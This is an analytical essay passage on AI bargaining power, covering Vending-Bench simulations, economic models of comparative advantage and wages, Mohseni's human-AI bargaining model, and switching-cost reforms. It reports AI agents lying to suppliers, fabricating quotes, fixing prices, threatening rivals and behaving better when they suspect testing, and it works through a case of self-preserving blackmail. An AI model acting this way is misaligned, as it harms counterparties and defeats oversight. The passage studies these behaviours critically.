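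A broken truce harms a rival differently from a hidden supplier or a threatened cutoff, because the rival overestimates the deal while its alternatives stay as good as before. Suppose two agents agree to charge $2.50, and one of them drops its price to $2.40. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the agent that kept its word loses most of its sales until it notices. Its overestimate of the deal is e in the accounting, as it is when a customer overlooks a fee.

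Some reports confuse the results of this round. Vending Times writes that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, at $11,182, but that was its record-setting average over five solo runs. According to TechFeed, which summarizes another outlet's article, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke the most promises in the Arena, but a $400 gap in one round is weak evidence of whether that helped or hurt it.

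Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, to keep a cartel together, Opus 4.8 often threatened other agents with a price war if they didn't stick to the agreed prices. It told one competitor that it and an ally had far deeper reserves, and that the competitor "would bleed out first".

Suppose the competitor earns $30 a day in the cartel, could earn $40 by undercutting the others, and would earn $5 in a price war. It would leave if there were no threat, but the threat lowers its payoff from refusing the cartel's terms from $40 to $5, so it stays. This fits the definition of coercion used here, with g equal to 35.

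Competitors normally cut prices against each other, though, and customers would benefit from the cuts. Unlike an ordinary price cut, this threat comes with a demand, which makes it harmful because the target can avoid the price war only by charging customers more.

### Models that did less of this

Andon Labs nevertheless considered Opus 4.8 a step forward. It found no instances of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, such as lying about refunds or using control over supplies to set a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than those models did. Andon Labs counts Opus 4.8's price-war threats as part of price-fixing, so the result is somewhat less reassuring to anyone who considers those threats power-seeking.

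Opus 4.8 may have looked harmless partly because it played badly. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". It often left its own machine mostly empty, so it was poorly placed to make rivals depend on it for supplies.

In earlier tests, GPT-5.5 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and still made more money in the Arena. It refunded every customer who had received a faulty item, while Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. It also quoted real prices to suppliers, whereas Opus 4.7 made quotes up. GPT-5.5 did join price cartels in those tests, but it never accepted an invitation to collude in the five Arena runs with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

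In those five runs, only Fable 5 started a cartel, though Opus 4.8 accepted invitations. Five runs are very few, so Andon Labs ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is still weak evidence that the models differ, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if both were equally inclined to collude.

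Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. The extra emails don't explain the whole difference, because the share of emails in which Fable 5 tried to coordinate prices was more than twice Opus 4.8's.

Misconduct has risen and fallen from one Claude model to the next. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was more aggressive than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 was milder than either, and Fable 5 partly returned to the more aggressive behavior. These models also differ in ability, so more capable AI systems do not always treat their rivals worse, and training evidently affects their behavior too.

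### Uneven bargaining, and whether the loser notices

Vending-Bench also gives some idea of how differences in AI negotiators' skill affect prices. In Andon Labs' tests, Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Someone who let Opus 4.8 do her buying might not notice that she had overpaid. She would see that the goods had arrived and that the bill matched the agreed price, but she would also need to know what another negotiator would have got from the same supplier. This loss resembles the one in the study of German employees, who judged other jobs by their own pay. Opus 4.8 did little better as a seller, sometimes refusing to lower its prices even when sales had stopped.

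Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers, which may account for part of its advantage. Fable 5 also told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated bids.

We can treat such a lie as another way of hiding someone's alternatives. Suppose a supplier asks $30 for a crate that is worth $20 to it unsold. The buyer would pay $30 but claims to have another offer at $22. The supplier believes it will lose the sale unless it matches that offer, so it sells for $22. If it had refused, the buyer would have paid the full $30. The supplier underestimated its payoff from refusing by $10 and ended up $8 worse off.

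Lying to suppliers may be more profitable in the Arena than it would be for a company that hoped to keep its suppliers for decades. A supplier that hears the same claim every week might stop believing it, but each agent's year in the Arena ends before a bad reputation can follow it into another business.

### Blackmail

Blackmail makes refusal worse for the target without any trade between the parties. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", AI models resorted to blackmail in invented workplace scenarios.

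Suppose a manager plans to replace an AI, which would save his company 20, and the AI threatens to reveal a secret of his unless he changes his mind. If exposure would cost him 50, the threat makes refusing worth 50 less to him, and he keeps the AI. Because he knows exactly what his options are, the whole loss is g.

An AI can make such a threat just by reading someone's private messages and sending one email, so a company can make it harder by limiting what the AI can read and whom it can contact.

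Like Basu's landlord, the AI gains nothing by carrying out its threat after a refusal. The manager might refuse in the hope that it won't, but he would be taking a considerable risk because he doesn't fully understand how the system behaves.

The evidence for later Claude models is broader but less direct. Anthropic has one AI investigate another in thousands of staged conversations and scores the results for problems that include inappropriate attempts at self-preservation, the motive in this example. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.5 on self-preservation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, reports very low scores for a group of concerning behaviours that includes self-preservation. On most of these behaviours, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

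These are averages, and Anthropic points out that rare but severe behaviour can produce the same average as common but mild behaviour. One successful act of blackmail could matter more than a thousand slightly evasive answers. We therefore can't infer from a low average how a model would behave in the few situations where blackmail would work.

### Why Anthropic's own tests look more reassuring

Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 overall, but Andon Labs found Fable 5 clearly worse in its simulated markets. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released on the same day as the Arena round in which Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, reports "no new concerning alignment properties".

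These findings can all be correct. Anthropic's audits cover a much wider range of situations, most of which have nothing to do with markets. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that it had done little internal testing of long-running situations in which agents compete. Earlier Claude models had also broken truces in the Arena. A model could be honest with the person it works for and still treat that person's competitors badly.

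The second kind of behaviour matters more to the people on the other side of a deal. For example, a landlord's accountant may be completely loyal to the landlord, but that loyalty doesn't help the tenants.

### Instructions to win, and knowing it is a game

The instructions explain some of the bad behaviour. In the solo version, Andon Labs told models it would judge them only on their bank balance and expected them to "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic called this language unusually direct. It wasn't sure how much the wording had contributed, but it advised developers to be more careful with such instructions when using Opus 4.6 than with earlier models.

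This excuse is only partly convincing, because GPT-5.5 was also competing for profit and refunded its customers anyway. Many businesses would tell an AI to maximize their profits without adding that it shouldn't lie to suppliers, because they would expect an employee to know that. The threat of shutdown and the rule that ranks each agent against its rivals are more artificial.

The models often seem to have known that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only simulated. A model might behave better when it believes that real people would get hurt.

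But this awareness could also make a model behave better in tests than it would elsewhere. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules", and in another case considered whether someone would report it. Andon Labs thinks that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it did so more to avoid the consequences than on principle. If that is right, the model might behave worse when it expects nobody to be watching.

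Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Yet it lied to suppliers, and it colluded with rivals after describing price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". Andon Labs speculates, from a small number of runs, that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, regardless of how much harm it does. If so, that would be bad for anyone who depends on an AI for her alternatives, since an outsider could easily mistake a hidden supplier or a slightly worse recommendation for an innocent error.

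Testers can try to make simulations harder to recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute used new methods for this when it tested Mythos 5 on a different question, whether it would compromise AI safety research. According to Anthropic, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test in the main version. But when the institute asked it to distinguish real records from imitations, it was right 84 percent of the time. So even if a model doesn't mention a test, it may have recognised it.

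### Mechanisms nobody has yet seen in the Arena

The table matches the reported behaviour to the accounting.

| Behaviour | Models | Mechanism | Main limit on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent rivals to expensive suppliers and hid cheap ones | Opus 4.6 | m, less knowledge of alternatives | Details come from press accounts |
| Sold to a rival with no stock at high mark-ups | Opus 4.6 | Exploitation of a weak position | No sign that it caused the shortage |
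| Made a rival dependent and threatened its supply | Early Mythos Preview | s, used as a threat | One report, on a replaced version |
| Planned to make a rival dependent | Fable 5 | s, intended | One instance |
| Threatened a price war to hold up a cartel | Opus 4.8 | g, a lower payoff from refusing | Resembles ordinary competition |
| Broke price agreements | Opus 5, and less often its rivals | e, an overvalued deal | One round |
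| Invented rival quotes | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Opus 5 | m, for the supplier | Simulated suppliers |

None of these agents interfered with an alternative that didn't involve dealing with the agent itself, as colonial governments did when they took farmland. The early Mythos Preview could withhold its own goods, but it did not stop other suppliers from selling to its rival. The agents also did not sign up rivals one at a time so that refusing left each remaining rival more isolated, although Opus 4.6 came close when it told one player that another had already agreed to its prices.

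The losers in these tests were other AIs and simulated customers and suppliers. A human shopkeeper might have checked Opus 4.6's claims with a few wholesalers, or she might have been busier and more trusting than GPT-5.2. People took part in the study of sponsored books, where assistants steered their choices, but none of them risked losing their livelihood. Experiments could measure how people would respond fairly directly by having them run some of the machines for real money, with an AI as one of the suppliers, and recording how many found a better price elsewhere before the year ended.

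## Whether people can end up worse off than before AI by agreeing to its terms

A shopkeeper who distrusted an AI supplier could go back to the wholesalers and run her vending machine without it. The classic economic case for trading with someone more capable than yourself relies on having such a fallback. If each side can get by alone, neither will accept a trade that leaves it worse off than it would be alone, so any trade they agree to must benefit both.

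### Trading with someone who is better at everything

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo showed that both sides can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In his example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth, and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal is better at both, but it has a *comparative advantage* in wine, meaning it gives up less cloth than England does for each unit of wine it makes.

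If each country makes one unit of each product for itself, England needs 220 men and Portugal 170. If England makes all the cloth, Portugal makes all the wine, and they swap one unit for one unit, England needs 200 men and Portugal 160.

Both countries would also gain at other prices. England gains if it gets more than 0.83 units of wine for a unit of cloth, because the 100 men who made the cloth could have made that much wine at home. Portugal gains if it pays less than 1.125 units. These limits are the two countries' participation constraints. A country that refuses to trade gets exactly what it would have had if the other country did not exist.

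The example assumes that capital and workers mostly stay in their own country. Ricardo noted that if capital and workers moved freely, it would be advantageous to make both products in Portugal. He thought that people's reluctance to send their wealth abroad usually prevented this. No similar reluctance keeps electricity and land in human use, and their owners may supply them to an AI that pays more.

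### Noah Smith's case for human jobs

The economics writer Noah Smith applied comparative advantage to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay he reposted with clarifications in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting the number of people. His main candidate for that limit is computing power.

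In Smith's example, an hour-long appointment with an AI doctor uses a gigaflop of computing power and is worth $1,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so anyone who used it for medicine would give up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human doctor keeps her patients because the computing power is worth more in engineering. Smith adds that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it.

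He makes an exception for energy, which people also need. If AI's owners can turn energy into more computing power, they might bid up energy prices until people can't afford fuel or food.

Suppose we change his example so that anyone can get another gigaflop for $20 worth of energy and equipment, and five hours with the human doctor do as much good as one hour with the AI. Nobody would pay her more than $4 an hour. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she might not be able to live on that wage, especially if the computers also made her food and heating more expensive.

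Smith doubts that this will happen. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting computing power. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also argues that computing will stay scarce. It calculates that today's chips could become only about 140 times denser before their components reach the size of an atom, and that demand grows faster than costs fall. But it points out that computing will always need land and electricity, which should worry people who need them too.

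Smith's other reason is that most governments would stop AI from using so much energy that people starved. He now reads his essay as a case for laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can take. He may well be right about what governments would do, but *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, points out that this is a prediction about politics. People would be relying on their governments to protect them, and comparative advantage would protect them only after those governments had limited AI's use of energy.

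According to the same reply, workers use valuable things and may waste them. If a human driver's accidents cost a delivery company $50 a day more than an AI's, and an AI driver costs $40 a day to run, the company would turn down a human who offered to drive for nothing. He could look for work that uses less expensive equipment, but he would have trouble finding work that uses no scarce resources.

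### What it takes to be self-sufficient

In Ricardo's example of comparative advantage, England can turn down a bad price for its cloth because it has its own land and Portugal will leave it alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an online essay, argues that Ricardo's result needs both conditions. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out. When cars arrived, people found better uses for the land and effort that horses required, and sent many horses to slaughter.

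The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who observed that Europeans did not leave Native Americans their land and get rich by trading with them. The essay agrees about the history but says Ricardo's model does imply that Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully. The model leaves out that they could sometimes gain even more by taking the land. If the ruler of England had conquered Portugal, he might have made everyone there produce wine, as in Ricardo's example, but whether the Portuguese gained would have depended on what he wanted for them.

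Economists noticed early on that workers can lose their living to animals that eat the same food. Ricardo described a farmer who takes the food of fifty of his hundred men and gives it to horses because they produce more with it. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), gives figures for a similar case. Twenty men on a farm grow enough to feed themselves and six others, who serve the owner. Five horses can do the work of ten men but eat as much as eight. If the horses replace ten of the men, the farm still grows enough food for 26 men, but after the horses are fed there is only enough for 18, made up of ten workers and eight servants. The owner switches because he gains two servants.

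Senior thought this was happening in Ireland and causing much of the distress there. He expected the harm to be temporary, because better farming would eventually produce more food for everyone. A labourer who lost his place could not wait for that, and he could not grow his own food if the landlord had merged his plot into the larger farm.

### Wages when AI can do every job

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a more general argument about wages. It starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

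output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output.

If AI can do everything a worker can, each new AI adds to the labour supply, L. If capital grows at the same rate as labour and land stays fixed, the formula implies that wages are inversely proportional to L^c. For example, if c is 0.2 and both labour and capital grow a hundredfold, wages fall by about 60 percent. Technology would have to become 2.5 times as productive to offset this.

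AI would also speed up invention, so Epoch AI considers it plausible that wages will hold up or rise for many years after AI can do every job. It is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs to the same amount of land would push wages down.

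Hunger used to set a lower limit on wages, because when workers who couldn't feed themselves died, labor became scarcer, which pushed wages back up. If AIs can replace people, the limit becomes the cost of running an AI, which may be lower than the cost of feeding a person. The Epoch AI essay gives a rough guess of a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These are one author's judgments rather than results of the formula, and they already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

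Comparative advantage is consistent with this. It implies that people can do better by working and trading than by not doing so, which is true even of someone who earns $1 a day instead of nothing. Smith himself recommends a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

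Low wages would not make everyone poor. Someone who owned land or shares in AI companies could live very well without a job, and a government could tax those companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on keeping their property or on the government continuing to pay them. Epoch AI's argument is about wages and does not establish how secure either source of income would be.

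### A model of bargaining with an AI

In the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when people who reach an agreement with an AI end up better off than before the AI existed. He compares their payoff with their no-interaction baseline, but assumes that bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point. This is the payoff they get if they reach no agreement, and it can be lower than the baseline.

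In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The AI uses its share to pursue some goal of its own, and produces more if people cooperate.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without people's help |
| x̄ | The upkeep share, which is the smallest share that keeps human workers and institutions going |
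| x_h | The share that makes people as well off as they were before AI |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | The fraction of its full output that the AI loses if bargaining fails |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

People's payoff from a share x is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how productive they are with their resources. Before AI, they had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI makes people more productive, so they need less than before to be equally well off. If s rises to 5, they need only a fifth of the resources, which means that x_h = 0.2.

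Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it keeps all the resources and does without people's help, it gets the fraction θ of its full output. If it gives people a share x that covers their upkeep, it gets 1 − x. It will therefore never give them more than 1 − θ. Both sides can do better than their baselines only if this maximum is more than people need:

θ < 1 − (the larger of x̄ and x_h)

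When x_h is 0.2 and the upkeep share is smaller, θ has to be below 0.8, which means the AI must depend on people for more than a fifth of its output.

This condition does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI that becomes ten times as capable gets ten times as much with or without people's help, so it will still give up the same fraction of its resources for that help. That fraction falls, and people do worse, when the AI needs their help less.

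People might also get a good deal because they can damage the AI. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its full output when bargaining fails, it will give up a share of up to 1 − θ + γ to avoid that. An AI with θ = 0.9 and γ = 0.15 would give people up to 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 they need to be as well off as before AI. But the AI would still prefer that people did not exist, because it could get 0.9 without them and gets at most 0.8 if it gives them the 0.2 they need.

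This second kind of leverage can disappear as AI improves. Suppose people could destroy 30 units of output. That is 30 percent of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only 3 percent for one that can produce 1,000. If the second AI did not depend on people at all, it would give them at most a 0.03 share to avoid the damage, far less than 0.2.

### A deal that both sides prefer and people lose by

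The condition shows only whether a good deal is possible. The deal the two sides reach depends on their bargaining power, meaning advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

Suppose people's productivity is 5, the AI keeps half its productivity without them (θ = 0.5), and people would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed (δ = 0.5). That loss is severe, since at their old productivity people would have to lose about 62 percent of their resources to be that badly off. Suppose also that the upkeep share is 0.05 and that the AI would lose only people's help in a conflict.

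Since θ is well below 0.8, some deal benefits both sides. The table follows from Mohseni's formulas and expresses the AI's output as a fraction of the most it could produce.

| AI's bargaining power | People's share | People's payoff | AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Nearly 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Bargaining fails | – | 0.32 | 0.50 |

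If people and the AI have equal bargaining power, people end up above their pre-AI baseline of 0.632. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, they get about 0.316, half their baseline. They still accept, because the AI offers them slightly more than they would get if bargaining failed. The agreement raises the AI's output from 0.50 to 0.92.

Mohseni generalizes the last deal, proving that as the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, people's payoff approaches the larger of their disagreement payoff and the value of the upkeep share. Here, upkeep alone would be worth 0.221 to people, slightly less than their disagreement payoff, so the AI has to offer a bit more to get their agreement.

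People in this example understand the offer and their alternatives, and they are right to accept. If failure would hurt them so much because of the AI's actions, the whole loss is g in the accounting above. Unlike Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Mohseni does not model where the threat comes from or what resources it requires. But he proves that the share people accept never rises when δ rises, so an AI that could raise δ with few resources would have a reason to do so.

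The AI in the example could dictate terms to people even though it relies on them for half of its output, especially if they cannot act together. Basu's landlord had the same kind of power over workers despite needing their labour.

Bargaining power also matters across the wider set of 16,384 parameter combinations for which Mohseni solved the model. With an uncaring AI, a deal better than both baselines was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but the two sides reached such a deal in only 36.8 percent. He warns that these figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

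He also followed one imagined path in which AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. People fall below their baseline about a quarter of the way along, when the AI still depends on them for roughly two-thirds of its output. A deal that is good for people remains possible until nearly two-thirds of the way along. Watching only for the moment when AI no longer needs people could therefore give a false sense of security.

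### Competition among AIs

If several AIs wanted people's help, they would bid against each other. Mohseni agrees that this would raise people's share, but only up to 1 − θ, because no AI would offer more for help than the help is worth to it. With θ = 0.5, competition could bring people's payoff to 0.92. With θ = 0.9, the most they could get is 0.39, well below their baseline, no matter how many AIs were bidding. AIs that are copies of one model or have the same owner might not bid against each other.

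People compete with each other too. If an AI needs something that any of several similar groups could supply, the groups will undercut one another until the supplier gets only its disagreement payoff. In the example, the supplier would get 0.316 even if the AI could get what it needs only from these groups. A group does better if nobody can replace it, perhaps because it controls the supply of chips.

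In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays above its baseline without the AI's goodwill until θ reaches about 0.92. The other 95 percent need that goodwill at a much lower θ, because Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the same bargaining power and risk as the small group, they would not need it at θ = 0.5. Controlling chips could therefore protect their owners for a long time without protecting anyone else.

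### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that didn't need people might ignore them. Matthew Barnett, whose essay on AI rights Mohseni cites, argues that such an AI also has less reason to harm them. If it took nothing from anyone, δ would be 0, so people could refuse its terms and still have their full 0.632.

Mohseni accepts this and distinguishes two claims. The first, that people stop gaining from an uncaring AI once it no longer needs them, holds for any δ. The second, that they become worse off than they were before AI, requires δ to be above 0. If the AI stopped dealing with people, they would lose its benefits but might keep everything else they had.

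However, δ can be positive even if AIs aren't hostile. If AIs outbid people for electricity and farmland, those who refuse to deal with AI still have to pay the higher prices. A farmer who owned her land could sell it for a good price or keep it, but a tenant farmer could lose the land she rents at the next rent review. Whether AIs would want that much land and energy depends on their goals. An AI with a limited goal might be satisfied with very little, while one that always had a use for more would eventually compete with people for everything.

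### Growth could make people cheap to satisfy

AI might make the economy so productive that people could live well on a tiny share of it. In Mohseni's model, this is an increase in s. If s rises from 5 to 25, people need only 4 percent of the resources, instead of 20 percent, to be as well off as before AI.

This can help a great deal while the AI still needs people. With s = 25 and the other numbers unchanged, the upkeep share of 0.05 is worth 0.71 to people, which is above their baseline. Even an AI with all the bargaining power would then leave them better off than before, because it would lose their help if it gave them less. The result assumes that the upkeep share stays the same as people become more productive. If the AI could keep its workers going with a fifth as much, the upkeep share would fall to 0.01 and again be worth only 0.221.

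The protection also ends abruptly once θ reaches 0.95. The AI then no longer gains by providing people's upkeep, so there is no agreement and people get 0.316. Mohseni argues that growth makes people easier to satisfy but does not give an uncaring AI a reason to satisfy them. An AI that cared slightly might satisfy them if that took few enough resources.

He measures care by α, the weight that the AI puts on people's payoff compared with its own goal. An AI that no longer needs people gives up output by leaving them a share x_h, and the more capable it is, the more it gives up. In the example with s = 5, α must be above about 0.76 if the AI could produce 10 units with all the resources, and above 0.97 if it could produce 100. The exact weights depend on the units and mean little by themselves. Their rise towards 1 matters more, because it implies that a fixed amount of goodwill might become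 too little as the AI becomes more capable.

That rise depends on Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals, which is that the AI's gain from another unit of resources keeps growing compared with people's. If people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the required weight stays below 1. So the growth objection weakens his most pessimistic claim about how much care people would need.

AIs that care about people may also be outnumbered by AIs that don't. Suppose AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and most leave people 20 percent. An AI that leaves people nothing would multiply faster, unless it could expect to lose more than 20 percent of its resources to penalties. If monitors catch half of the AIs that leave nothing and take half of the resources of each one caught, the expected loss is 25 percent and the caring AIs remain the majority. If monitors catch only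 30 percent, the expected loss falls to 15 percent and the caring AIs are eventually outnumbered.

### Would the law protect people?

Laws normally let people refuse a deal without losing what they own. Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law everyone accepts matters most for getting along with machines, more than whether the machines share our values. People could then live on the income from their property, like retired workers. This would answer much of Epoch AI's worry about wages, at least for people who had property to begin with.

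In a related approach, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that AIs and people could trade repeatedly and each side would have something to lose by cheating. Mohseni replies that this works only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that the AI's gains from trading with people disappear as it stops depending on them. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans".

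In Mohseni's model, a law that punishes AIs raises γ, but it can keep an uncaring AI from pushing people below their baseline only while 1 − θ + γ is greater than x_h. If people had to enforce the law with resources the AI could easily match, γ would shrink as the AI improved. If other AIs enforced it, people would depend on how those AIs treated them. An AI might also obey the law because of how its developers had built it, but Mohseni counts that as a form of alignment rather than a substitute for it.

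His reply doesn't give quite enough weight to the possibility that AIs will need property law to deal with each other. A court that let one AI take people's land might then make all of them less secure. What an AI would lose if the law broke down could grow along with its output, so γ need not shrink. But a legal system can protect some owners and not others, as it did when colonial governments took African farmland for settlers. AIs might similarly respect each other's property without respecting ours.

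People could also lose a law's protection by agreeing to change it. Those who need an AI's help to run hospitals or defend a country might accept a weaker law in exchange. An agreement to protect people's property is therefore most useful if it still binds the AI later, when people have less to bargain with. Mohseni shows that if the AI can't make that promise binding, people may rationally stop its development even though both sides could have gained by continuing.

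If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, as some people expect, a law would only have to bind its owners. The bargaining problem would still exist, but the stronger party would be the people who control the AI. They might be easier to hold to account than an AI, but they would need other people's work less than any past employer did.

### What the argument takes for granted

Mohseni proves what happens at each level of independence, bargaining power and exposure to harm. He assumes, without proof, that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on people, bargain better, suffer less from conflict and be able to leave people worse off if they refuse its terms. If he is wrong about independence, exchange alone could keep people above their baseline indefinitely, provided the AI did not gain too much bargaining power.

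Mohseni expects AI to become more independent of people because AI that could do every human job would need no human workers, and robots that could make chips and build power stations would free it from human supply chains. But an AI could be better than any scientist and still depend on people, since it might stop working within weeks if they stopped repairing the power grid. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have modelled economies in which new tasks for people keep appearing as machines take over old ones, and Mohseni acknowledges that AI's dependence on people need not end if that continues.

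Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people to keep an advantage because they care about other people. For example, a patient may want a human nurse even if a robot is more skilful. This preference would preserve jobs that other people pay for, but it would not make an AI with its own goals need nurses, and patients would still need an income to pay them.

The model also treats humanity and AI as two parties dividing one fixed unit of resources. But some people would work closely with AIs while others would never deal with them, and new technology could open up resources that neither side can use today. Mohseni's results for separate groups suggest that most people would be worse off if humanity were not united. More resources would help people only if they could obtain some of them, or if the AIs that obtained them left people's land and energy alone.

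## Which safeguards protect the payoff from refusing

In Mohseni's model, people get better terms when they would lose less if negotiations failed. Governments have sometimes reduced what people lose by refusing, and economists have measured the effects. For example, after Britain stopped prosecuting workers who quit, wages rose more where employers had prosecuted more. Economists have better data on two recent reforms, one that let migrant workers change employers and one that let phone customers keep their numbers when they switched carriers. The companies restrained by these reforms could not change the new rules themselves, but an advanced AI might be able to.

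### Migrant workers who could change employers

Migrants make up about 96 percent of the private workforce in the United Arab Emirates. A migrant's visa used to tie him to one employer, usually for three years. When his contract ended, he could join another firm only if his employer gave him a "No-Objection Certificate". Otherwise, he had to renew with the same employer or leave the country for at least six months. In January 2011, the government stopped requiring the certificate for workers whose contracts had expired.

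In *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016) used the reform to measure employers' power over migrants. The figures here come from an earlier draft, *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market* (2015). The economists used payroll records to compare workers whose contracts ended before the reform with workers whose contracts ended after it. Each contract's end date depended on when the worker had signed, usually three years earlier, so neither workers nor employers could have chosen it with the reform in mind.

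After the reform, workers' pay rose by about 11 percent more at the end of a contract than it had before, or about 120 dirhams a month on average pay of roughly 1,100 dirhams ($300). The chance that a worker would change employers when his contract ended roughly doubled, but it rose by only about 2 percentage points. Pay rose by nearly as much among workers who stayed with the same firm. Employers evidently had to offer more because workers could now leave, even though few did.

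Workers also became less likely to leave the country, so the reform changed whose pay the economists could observe. Under extreme assumptions about the pay of those who left, the effect could be anywhere from 3 to 18 percent. The government shortened new contracts from three years to two at the same time, so the right to leave an employer may not explain the whole rise. Naidu and colleagues consider competition for workers the main explanation. They estimate that pay rose from 56 percent to as much as 73 percent of what workers added to output, though this depends on their model.

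Firms with more contracts expiring after the reform hired fewer new migrants, and those who weren't hired as a result lost the opportunity altogether. These firms also paid new migrants about 3 percent less at first, although the result for pay was not significant in every sample. New migrants could expect better pay once their first contract ended, so a lower starting wage doesn't prove that they were worse off overall. A rule that helps people leave AI services could likewise make companies less willing to offer new users generous terms.

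### Phone customers who could keep their numbers

People who changed mobile phone companies used to lose their numbers and have to tell everyone the new one. Regulators in many countries have since required companies to let customers keep their numbers.

Lyons (2010), in *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*, compared 30 countries between 1999 and 2006. Where the official target for transferring a number was five days or less, average prices fell by 8 to 9 percent after about a year, and by an estimated 12 to 15 percent in the long run. Where the target was longer, customers also had the right to keep their numbers, but Lyons found no significant effect on prices.

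In Britain, transferring a phone number originally took 25 days on average, and only 12 percent of residential customers who switched companies used their right to keep their numbers. When the average fell to five days, 18 percent of residential switchers and 80 percent of business switchers kept theirs.

Other studies found lower prices. In *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2016) estimated that prices fell by at least 4.15 percent across 15 EU countries and that consumers gained at least €2.15 per person per quarter. In *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025) estimated that US prices fell by 5.4 percent after portability began in 2003. The US estimate is less certain because all the major markets introduced portability at once, leaving none without it for comparison.

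Chen and colleagues also found that customers moved to better networks. AT&T, which had the worst service in their data, lost 4.2 percentage points of market share, while Verizon, which had the best, gained 1.3. The two had cut their prices by almost the same percentage. Some customers had apparently put up with bad service to keep their numbers.

Easier switching does not always lower prices. In South Korea, a study cited by Lyons found that number portability reduced the cost of switching by more than 35 percent, but prices showed no obvious change when it began. Buehler and Haucap (2003) pointed out in *Mobile Number Portability* that once people can keep their numbers, callers can't tell from a number which network they are calling. They may then not know what the call costs, and companies may charge more for it. Portability therefore reduces the exit cost, s, but makes some prices harder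 to know.

### The EU's rules for large platforms

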